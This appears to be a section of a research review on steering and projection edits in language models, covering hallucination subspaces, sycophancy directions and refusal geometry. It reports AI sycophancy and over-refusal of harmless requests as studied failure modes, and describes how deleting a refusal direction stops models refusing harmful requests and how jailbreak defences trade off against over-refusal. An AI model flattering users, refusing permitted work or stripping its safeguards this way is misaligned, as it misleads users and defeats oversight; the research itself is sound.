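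A better global subspace can beat the adaptive method. Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, kept the true captions and altered the images. They partly covered each image in noise, then used an image generator to restore it according to a false caption, which could add an object such as a bunch of grapes. The differences between the activations for the altered and original images gave one subspace per layer, which they projected out for every input. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell to 13.05% in LLaVA-1.5, 18.48% in MiniGPT-4 and 13.60% in mPLUG-Owl2. All three rates are lower than the adaptive method's, and the BLEU scores are higher.

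Changing the source of the examples lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by 2.15 points relative to Nullu, while the adaptive method lowered it by 0.60. Altering both captions and images gave a rate of 15.71%, so more varied examples did not help. Dastmalchi and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on eight kinds of hallucination and found improvements in all of them, with some of the largest on attributes. They had built the subspace from images with false objects, so this is evidence that different error types share a component.

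*HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), another adaptive method, builds new subspaces at every token. It preserves the part of the activation that lies along directions estimated from the image and shrinks the rest, most strongly along directions estimated from the preceding text. Its hallucination rates on the same three models were 13.0%, 23.6% and 13.6%. It matched the global edit of Dastmalchi and colleagues on two models and did much worse on MiniGPT-4.

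Lin and colleagues tested the input-dependent parts of their method and found that the gate, which determines whether to edit an activation at all, mattered far more than adjusting the strength of the edit. Using fixed strengths raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%, while removing the gate raised it to 22.9%, which is worse than with no edit.

The clearest failure of a fixed edit comes from steering. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2025) computed a vector for each POPE question by contrasting the model's activations after a correct and an incorrect answer. Adding the average vector to LLaVA-1.5 lowered its accuracy on questions about common objects from 80.2% to 78.4%. Using a small network to predict a vector for each input instead raised accuracy to 83.8%. The ranking was the same on the other two sets of questions.

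However, the vector should point from "no" to "yes" when the object is present and the opposite way when it is absent, so averaging over equal numbers of each would largely cancel it out. The fixed vector could therefore fail even if all the errors lay along one direction. The result shows that the correction must depend on the question, but not that hallucinations occupy several subspaces.

### Do the clusters correspond to kinds of error?

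Cheraghian and colleagues describe each cluster as a distinct mode of hallucination, but they did not check whether the clusters matched object, attribute and relation errors. The clusters could instead reflect scene type or caption length. K-means returns as many clusters as researchers request, whether or not the data have natural groups. Cheraghian and colleagues chose the number that gave the best captions: 7 for LLaVA-1.5, 11 for MiniGPT-4 and 5 for mPLUG-Owl2. CHAIR and POPE measure only object hallucination, so they can't show whether the method repairs attribute or relation errors.

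Separate evidence suggests that errors differ internally. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked three models about properties that objects in the pictures did not have. They measured each model's preference for "yes" with the real image and with a blank grey one. The preference with the grey image, which reflects language habits alone, barely predicted which questions the model got wrong. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had linked object errors to such habits.

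Zhang and colleagues also found that different attributes needed different repairs. Adjusting the threshold for "yes" according to the grey-image preference lowered the rate of false answers about colour in Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 33.8% to 22.2%, but did not lower it for materials. For six materials with high error rates, training a separate add-on for each word lowered the average error rate from 38.1% to 23.9%. Attribute errors therefore seem to have at least two forms, so even a cluster of only attribute errors might mix them. Zhang and colleagues did not look for these forms among the clusters.

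### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 all date from 2023, and the CHAIR results reported here for Nullu and the adaptive projection don't cover newer models. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a different input-dependent edit on newer models. The edit lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.4% to 43.2% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% in InternVL3.

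Longer captions offer more chances for error, so the higher starting rate in Qwen2.5-VL doesn't mean that it hallucinates more than LLaVA-1.5. The results for Nullu come from captions of at most 64 tokens. *SHIELD* (2025) reports a rate of 48.8% for an unedited model whose captions could run to 512 tokens.

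## Sycophancy

Naming an object that isn't in the picture never improves a caption, but agreeing with the user is often correct. An edit for sycophancy therefore has to remove incorrect agreement and keep correct agreement, which is only possible if the model represents the two differently.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a user proposes an answer to an arithmetic or factual question and the reply either repeats that answer or gives a different one. They define sycophantic agreement as repeating a wrong answer and genuine agreement as repeating a right one. They varied praise independently of correctness. The dialogues introduce the user as a mathematics professor, so calling the user brilliant for a simple subtraction is excessive.

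The direction for each behaviour was the difference in means at the last token of the reply, combined across nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. They began to diverge around layer 10 and had a similarity of about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine, compared with 7% in late layers. An edit to an early layer would therefore probably affect both kinds of agreement.

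Among replies that agree with the user, the sycophantic ones are exactly the false ones, and the model has already written its answer by the last token. Part of the difference between the two directions may therefore be a general signal for falsehood. Such a signal is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since sycophantic lying was an outlier in the truth-probe results described earlier. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

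To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they added each one at a single layer and measured all three behaviours. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
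| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The steering was selective, but it made the model more sycophantic. The model almost never agreed with a wrong claim before the edit, because the researchers had kept only questions it knew well. The experiment therefore shows that the direction is sufficient for sycophantic agreement, but not that it is necessary.

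They also deleted the subspace for one behaviour and tried to detect the others. Detection of sycophantic agreement fell to chance when they deleted its own subspace, but this was nearly guaranteed because the vector used for detection lies in or close to that subspace. It is more informative that detection in later layers survived the deletion of the subspaces for genuine agreement and praise, although deleting the genuine-agreement subspace weakened it in the first ten layers. Steering also remained selective after they deleted the other two behaviours' subspaces. They did not test whether any of these deletions would make a sycophantic model less sycophantic.

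The effects were much smaller in more natural conversations. On 2,451 prompts adapted from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting a large multiple of the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered this only to 45.3%. Genuine agreement changed by 0.2 points, but it started at only 6.2%.

SYCON-Bench tests models over several turns of pressure. Adding a vector estimated from the benchmark's own replies made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, while the genuine-agreement vector made it give in only 0.02 turns earlier. The two vectors differed less in how many times they made the model change its position, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither benchmark is designed to elicit praise, so the evidence that praise is separate comes mainly from the constructed dialogues.

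These results are compatible with earlier work that successfully steered "sycophancy" with one vector. A difference-in-means vector computed from examples of several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so adding it can shift several of them at once.

### Three proposed modes

Agreement with a mistaken user might take several forms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three: a passive affiliative mode that preserves warmth, strategic ingratiation that wins approval, and a defensive mode that avoids conflict. They name these after human motives but don't claim that a model has such motives.

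They wrote a persona prompt for each of the three modes and a neutral prompt, then ran Gemma-2-9B with all four on 948 situations involving social pressure. In one situation, colleagues and a respected manager endorse a marketing strategy that the responder privately thinks is flawed. They then subtracted the neutral activation from each persona's activation in the same situation, which removed the situation's own contribution.

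Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards. GPT-4o-mini, reading only the replies, identified the right prompt 57.8% of the time, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 57.5%. Chance was 20%, because the choices also included the neutral prompt and an anti-sycophantic one. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained for the task and read activations that came straight after a persona prompt, so they only had to detect which prompt the model had received.

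The researchers then tested whether a few directions could produce each mode and whether the model needed them.

| Measure | Affiliative | Ingratiating | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy from the reply | 48.6% | 72.0% | 18.7% |
| Sufficiency, 8 directions at layer 18 | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.40 ± 2.32 |
| Necessity, 32 directions at layer 22 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

To test sufficiency, the researchers added each mode's average shift, restricted to its eight leading directions, to a neutral run. A score of 1 means the shift reproduced the persona prompt's full effect. Only the ingratiating score was stable across runs. For the other two modes, the standard deviations were several times the averages. The defensive score also changed from 1.53 with four directions to 0.12 with sixteen, and Jain and colleagues call it unreliable.

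For necessity, they deleted a mode's directions from a run with its persona prompt and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved:

necessity = (D_mode − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

D_mode is the shift after deleting the mode's directions, D_random is the shift after deleting the same number of random directions, and D_layer is the shift after setting the layer's whole output to zero. No mode exceeded 0.07 at any layer, even when the researchers chose the directions by a different method.

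The "less than 7%" disruption that Jain and colleagues report is relative to the damage from wiping out a whole layer, which would disrupt almost any reply, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy fell by less than 7%. The deletion also affected only one layer and the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still draw on the persona prompt through earlier tokens. The low scores are good evidence that these directions are not a bottleneck at that point, but weaker evidence about an edit that covers every token and layer.

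### Whether the persona prompts created the modes

To test whether the probes had only detected the persona prompts, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios with no persona, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral. A vulnerable person seeking reassurance was meant to trigger affiliative agreement, the prospect of promotion or recognition to trigger ingratiating agreement, and a hostile person to trigger defensive agreement. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22, compared with 33% by chance.

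The probes can therefore separate the modes without the persona prompts. But each mode now had its own kind of scenario, so a probe could succeed by detecting hostility or a promotion in the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the wording. A stricter test would pair every trigger with every mode, or at least compare the probes with a classifier given only the text.

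Transfer between the two settings was weaker, and probes trained with persona prompts did little better than chance on the new scenarios. Standardising each set of activations separately, which removes the constant shift caused by a persona prompt, raised accuracy to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. The directions for the same mode in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. Each mode therefore has something in common across the two settings, but an edit estimated from role-play could miss much of what happens in ordinary conversation.

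At layer 18, the modes' leading directions were almost parallel and accounted for about 40% of the variance in the shifts from neutral. The average shifts had cosine similarities of 0.87 for affiliative and defensive, 0.75 for affiliative and ingratiating, and 0.63 for ingratiating and defensive.

Some of this similarity comes from subtracting the same neutral activation n from each mode's activation. Suppose two modes' activations a and b are perpendicular to each other and to n, and all three have length 1. Then (a − n)·(b − n) = 1 and each difference has length √2, so the differences have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though a and b share no component. The observed values are all above 0.5, which suggests that the modes do share a component, though a smaller one than the raw values would indicate.

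Tests on attention heads also suggest that the three modes share much of the same mechanism. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for the affiliative mode than for the others, but none mattered specifically for the ingratiating or defensive mode. One common direction with smaller differences between modes fits these results better than three separate mechanisms. Jain and colleagues did not test whether deleting the common direction reduces all three, or whether steering can turn one mode into another.

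### Losing agreement with users who are right

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tests whether an edit meant to reduce sycophancy also suppresses correct agreement. For example, a user tells Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. Agreeing with both suggests deference, while agreeing with only one may reflect a stable preference. Six of the 25 topics are settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

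At layer 8, the edit added the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement. At the main strength, agreement on sycophantic topics fell by 89% of its starting value. Agreement with correct factual statements fell by 14% to 20%, depending on which statements are counted. A random direction produced a much smaller difference between the two groups, so the pattern isn't just a general effect of disturbing the model.

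The model's sycophancy depended on the prompt's framing. It agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics when the prompt described a casual conversation with a friend, 5% under a neutral framing, and 2% when told to answer as an expert.

At half the main strength, the edit did the most harm in the neutral framing, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Agreement with correct facts fell from 100% to 70% there, but by only 3 points in the casual framing. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six facts, with ten replies to each statement. In a separate run at the same strength, agreement with correct facts in the casual framing was 78%, so the 3-point figure may understate the loss. Even so, a conditional edit, such as the gated steering that researchers have tried in medical dialogue, could help in cases like this.

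The model's agreement rates with two opposing views on a topic, specifically the lower of the two, predicted how strongly the edit would affect that topic, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. The ethics of zoos was an exception. The model agreed with the opposing views 73% and 87% of the time, which looks sycophantic, but the reduction was 24% rather than the predicted 72%. Two topics can therefore look equally sycophantic by their agreement rates and respond very differently to the same edit.

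The subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement overlapped by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Yet the steering direction had nearly equal components in both subspaces. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, however, so the subspaces may partly reflect subject matter.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found much less damage to genuine agreement, probably because they used a different contrast. Their vector compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. The dual-stance vector compared all agreement with all disagreement, so nothing in its construction protected correct answers. Some side effects of "the sycophancy direction" thus depend on which examples researchers contrast to compute it, and a better contrast might avoid them without a conditional edit.

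### An absent signal or an edit in the wrong place

Studies of models that abandon correct answers when challenged seem to conflict on whether a usable direction exists. Aamir and Bin Adil found none in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B.

When challenged, the two models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of cases. Qwen switched most often after a plain "Are you sure?" (50%, against 38% after an emotional appeal), and Llama switched most often after the emotional appeal (52%, against 38% after "Are you sure?"). The same challenges corrected only about 13% of answers that were wrong at first, so making these models less likely to change their answers would probably prevent more errors than it caused.

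Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same behaviour in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and each attention head, then steered along the probes' directions. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that became wrong after a challenge.

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
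|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction in MLP outputs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the selected heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the right number, the sycophancy rate in Gemma fell from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. In Llama it fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is hard to explain by chance, although steering the heads in random directions also lowered the rate by 9 percentage points.

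The benefit shrank on other question sets. In Llama, the rate on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 63.9% to 58.8%, which was no better than with the truthful prompt. On ARC, a set of science questions, it fell from 53.4% to 46.7%. In Gemma, it fell by 7.6 points on MMLU and 0.9 on ARC.

Genadi and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for probes on Gemma's residual stream, but their examples appear to include the model's second reply, which often opens with an apology. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the reply began and found almost no signal. Detecting that a model has given in is much easier than predicting that it will, so both results can be correct.

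The successful steering edit, which added constant vectors to attention heads, was also a fixed linear edit of the residual stream. In Llama, each head's output passes through a fixed matrix and is then added to the stream, so adding a constant vector to a head is equivalent to adding some other constant vector to the stream at that layer. The residual-stream probe had therefore found a less useful vector, and the steering results don't show that the stream is the wrong place to edit. Probes on the separate heads may give better vectors because each head's signal is easier to isolate before the model adds the heads' outputs together.

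Model size may matter too, since Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up found stronger directions in larger models. Researchers could check whether the attention heads of the two small models contain a usable signal by training probes on them at the last token before the reply, testing the probes on held-out questions, and then steering the models.

### Fixed edits that work in many settings

Some fixed edits lower sycophancy across a wide range of prompts, which is evidence that not every context needs its own repair. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) added a fictitious expert's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They tested five models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on six prompt layouts. Before any edit, the models chose the expert's answer between 34% and 96% of the time. Moving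 the expert's claim from before the expert's biography to after it, with no other change to the text, raised the rate by up to 9.9 percentage points.

To build a steering vector, they identified the five tokens that contributed most to each sycophantic answer and replaced them with blanks. They then averaged the resulting differences in the last token's activation. Steering with this vector lowered sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and layout.

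In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors that other researchers had made for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge. These vectors were made without examples of sycophancy, although Kelkar and colleagues used some to choose the steering strength. They tested the vectors on philosophical questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the user's stated opinion. On average, the vectors for the three main critical roles changed the log-odds of the agreeing answer 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

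The table shows the remaining sycophancy rates. For Nguyen and colleagues, it gives the layout with the best result for each model.

| Study | Model and vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.5% | 24.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 25.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.0-8B | 33.7% | 24.3% |
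| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 32.7% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Skeptic | 59.7% | about 50% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, purpose-built | 59.7% | about 51% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, Skeptic | 84% | about 66% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, Judge | 84% | about 80% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, purpose-built | 84% | about 63% |

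Four of the five rates from Nguyen and colleagues are within one percentage point of 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. They interpret this convergence as a sign that deference is largely suppressed, but the models could also have stopped using their stored knowledge. Each question appeared once with each of its three wrong answers as the expert's claim. If the claim had no effect on a model that answered a share a of the questions correctly, its answer would match the claim in (1 − a)/3 of cases. That is 25% for a model that guesses and about 13% for one that gets 60% right. A rate of 25% therefore means either that the model was guessing or that it still deferred to the expert on some questions. The share of correct answers after steering would help distinguish these possibilities.

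The sign of the edit is also puzzling. The vector is the original activation minus the activation with the influential tokens blanked out, so it should point towards those tokens' influence. The published method adds a positive multiple of this vector, which should strengthen deference. The researchers also collected examples for the vector separately in each layout, so success in all 30 settings shows that the method is widely applicable, not that one direction works in all of them.

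In the test with two options, a rate of 50% is easier to defend because a model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. Gemma's log-odds still slightly favoured the user's answer after steering with the Skeptic vector. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also lowered sycophancy on average, though their effects varied widely. The effects of the critical role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, so part of their effect may come from disturbing the model. Steering did not seem to damage factual answers, since Qwen answered all 16 factual test claims correctly with the Skeptic or Judge vector, as it did without steering.

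The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value, though Kelkar and colleagues note that this doesn't establish separate mechanisms. A role's name did not reliably predict its effect on sycophancy. Steering towards the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from them did. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy.

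## Refusal and harmful compliance

A model can fail by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. If a single direction controls refusal for every request, a fixed edit that makes the model refuse harmful requests more often will also make it refuse harmless ones more often. Repair therefore depends on whether refusals have one internal form and whether the model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse.

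### One direction or a cone

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed one difference-in-means vector for each of several chat models. Deleting the vector's direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. They concluded that this direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

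Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many other directions with the same two effects. These form what they call a concept cone, the set of all nonzero vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors. The coefficients can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction weakens refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, especially in small models.

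A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 6, and a harmful request gives the activation (5, 5). Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), whose sum is 5. Deleting (0, 1) also leaves a sum of 5, and deleting any direction between them lowers the sum further. Deleting any direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore stops the refusal, even though refusal depends on only one quantity, the sum.

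The b's are perpendicular, but that does not make them independent. If r and v are perpendicular, deleting v leaves h·r unchanged at that point in the model. But the next layer computes its output from the edited activation, so it may add less along r. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that deleting either one weakened the other in later layers.

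They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if deleting either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer tested. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one had less effect than the last. Deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one. Changing a prompt's text could also weaken one of these directions, so it wasn't a dormant pathway that only an artificial edit could activate.

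Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. However, their test could give the same result if refusal were a single decision based on the sum of two independent signals. If the two coordinates in the example above were a small part of a much longer activation, deleting one would barely change the activation's cosine similarity with the other, and deleting both would lower the sum more than deleting one. They also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

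### Eleven categories of non-compliance

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories of non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. The last, labelled over-refusal, comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous questions with harmless ones that resemble them.

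For each category, they computed the difference in means between requests that call for non-compliance and harmless requests. Cosine similarities between categories in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the full range was much wider.

| Pair of categories | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and unqualified advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
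| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise explains little of this variation, since directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The safety and content categories formed one cluster, and the four non-safety categories formed another.

The moderate similarities are weak evidence that the directions share a component. Ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless requests, and subtracting a common average makes difference vectors more alike, as with the sycophancy personas. The two lowest similarities in the comparison both involve the over-refusal direction, which used its own harmless requests.

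The directions carry some information about why a model refuses. Joad and colleagues gave Gemma harmful requests that it already refused and steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. All of its refusals then cited its nature or its limited abilities. When they steered along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

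To check that the directions weren't just reflecting subject matter, the researchers rewrote the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topics. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests for abilities the model lacks, steering with the new direction raised refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety-based refusals raised those only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two further rewrites had no such effect.

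### A shared core with specific parts

Deleting a direction is a stronger test of what the categories share. Joad and colleagues deleted one direction estimated from safety data and measured how often each model still refused requests in each category. The table gives some of the results.

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
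| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

The researchers put the remaining refusal rate in the four non-safety categories at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though two of the twelve rates are well below that. Gemma's results are the easiest to interpret because it refused all of these requests before the edit. Deleting the direction removed nearly all its safety refusals and more than half of its other refusals, so refusals in the different categories depend partly, but not entirely, on the same direction. Llama and Qwen were tested on the same requests, but the comparison doesn't give their refusal rates before the edit.

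Another table in the same paper, which covers each category's direction separately, seems to contradict this result. Deleting the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen's. A difference this large suggests that the two results come from differently estimated safety directions, although the paper's text doesn't distinguish them. The broad effect therefore holds for one safety direction, but not for every direction computed from safety data.

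Joad and colleagues report that a direction estimated from all eleven categories together stopped most refusals, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. But their appendix gives lower figures for the mixed sampling method they describe, so this evidence needs a similar correction.

| Direction deleted | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Mixed, as reported in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
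| Mixed, average over five samples in the appendix | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

The 87.1% for Qwen matches an appendix result for a direction estimated from a single safety dataset. The main figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples when examples were chosen more selectively. Results also varied greatly between samples, from 17% to 64% in Qwen. The averages still far exceed the effect of the general safety direction, but they support a weaker claim than the main table does.

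Deleting the direction behind Gemma's 81.1% stopped 97% of refusals in the safety and content categories (including over-refusal), but only 41% in the four non-safety categories. This is the clearest sign that refusal has both shared and specific parts.

The weak effects of single-category directions are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. In the necessity check described earlier, deleting Gemma-2's difference-in-means direction for refusal also failed to reduce refusals, but deleting a corrected direction did reduce them. Some of Joad and colleagues' directions may likewise point mostly along unrelated features. Dormant refusal features could also hide the effect of a deletion by becoming active when others are suppressed.

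Joad and colleagues looked for the shared core with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384 in a layer, that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. But the researchers needed only ten features to steer the model, so many of the listed features may hardly matter. All the categories were also compared with the same pool of harmless requests, which again favours overlap.

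*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation mapped the refusal representation from a transformer to a state-space model, which has no attention layers, and that the representation still controlled refusal there. This suggests that different architectures can learn a similar refusal signal, but it is not evidence that one signal covers every category of refusal.

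### Why more refusal does not cure harmful compliance

If deleting a direction reduces refusal, adding it to every input might correct harmful compliance. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 requests, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the requests so that the model initially handled half of each group correctly.

In Gemma, steering along any of the eleven directions raised refusal of the first group to 92–100%, but also raised over-refusal to 93–100%. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%, since a model that refuses everything is correct on about half of these requests. Llama and Qwen gave similar results for most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which in Qwen left both rates near 50%.

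Steering trades harmful compliance against over-refusal because it shifts every request's score by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses when h·r exceeds 5. Two harmful requests score 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 6 and 1, so the model wrongly complies with the harmful request at 4 and wrongly refuses the harmless one at 6. Adding 2r to every activation changes the scores to 9, 6, 8 and 3, which corrects the harmful compliance but not the over-refusal. Adding 5r makes the model refuse all four requests. No multiple of r can correct both errors, because the harmless request that started at 6 will always score higher than the harmful one that started at 4.

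Later layers are nonlinear, so a real model may not follow this example exactly, but Gemma's results at different steering strengths fit it well. Each range in the table covers all eleven directions.

| Relative strength | Refusal where appropriate | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89–97% | 20–29% | 83–87% |
| 3 | 91–99% | 38–82% | 58–79% |
| 6 | 94–100% | 47–100% | 50–74% |
| 10 | 98–100% | 88–100% | 50–55% |

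Increasing the steering strength tenfold raised appropriate refusal by at most ten percentage points and pushed over-refusal close to 100%. The near-50% accuracy is therefore a result of strong steering, and mild steering is much more selective. However, it is hard to say how much mild steering helped, because the model may have behaved differently in this run even before steering. Over-refusal should have started at 50%, and steering towards refusal is unlikely to have halved it.

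Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, may also have its own direction. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that the model refused with ones it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with the direction separating refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. An edit might therefore reduce over-refusal without reducing appropriate refusals, although the over-refusal direction was less stable across samples.

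Training can produce the same trade-off as steering. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. One defence, RepBend, lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B from 63% to 2%, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in two over-refusal tests. Llama-3.1-8B trained with RepBend refused 88% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Conditional refusal steering tries to avoid over-refusal by adding a refusal vector only when a request appears harmful. This requires a signal of harm that is distinct from refusal.

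### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found such a signal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The second token comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

Harmful requests that the model accepted lay close to other harmful requests at the first place and close to other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused lay close to other harmless requests at the first place and close to other refused requests at the second. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse later. Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the directions from the two places had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

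Low similarity doesn't establish separate mechanisms, so the researchers also tested the effect of adding each direction. Adding either one could make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, they asked the model whether a request such as making a cake could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

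This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is a refusal-like word. When a reader raised this point in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow, mostly encoding the words of a refusal rather than a general decision to decline.

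A later replication had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially reversed 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that used vectors of matched length and compared them with a random direction.

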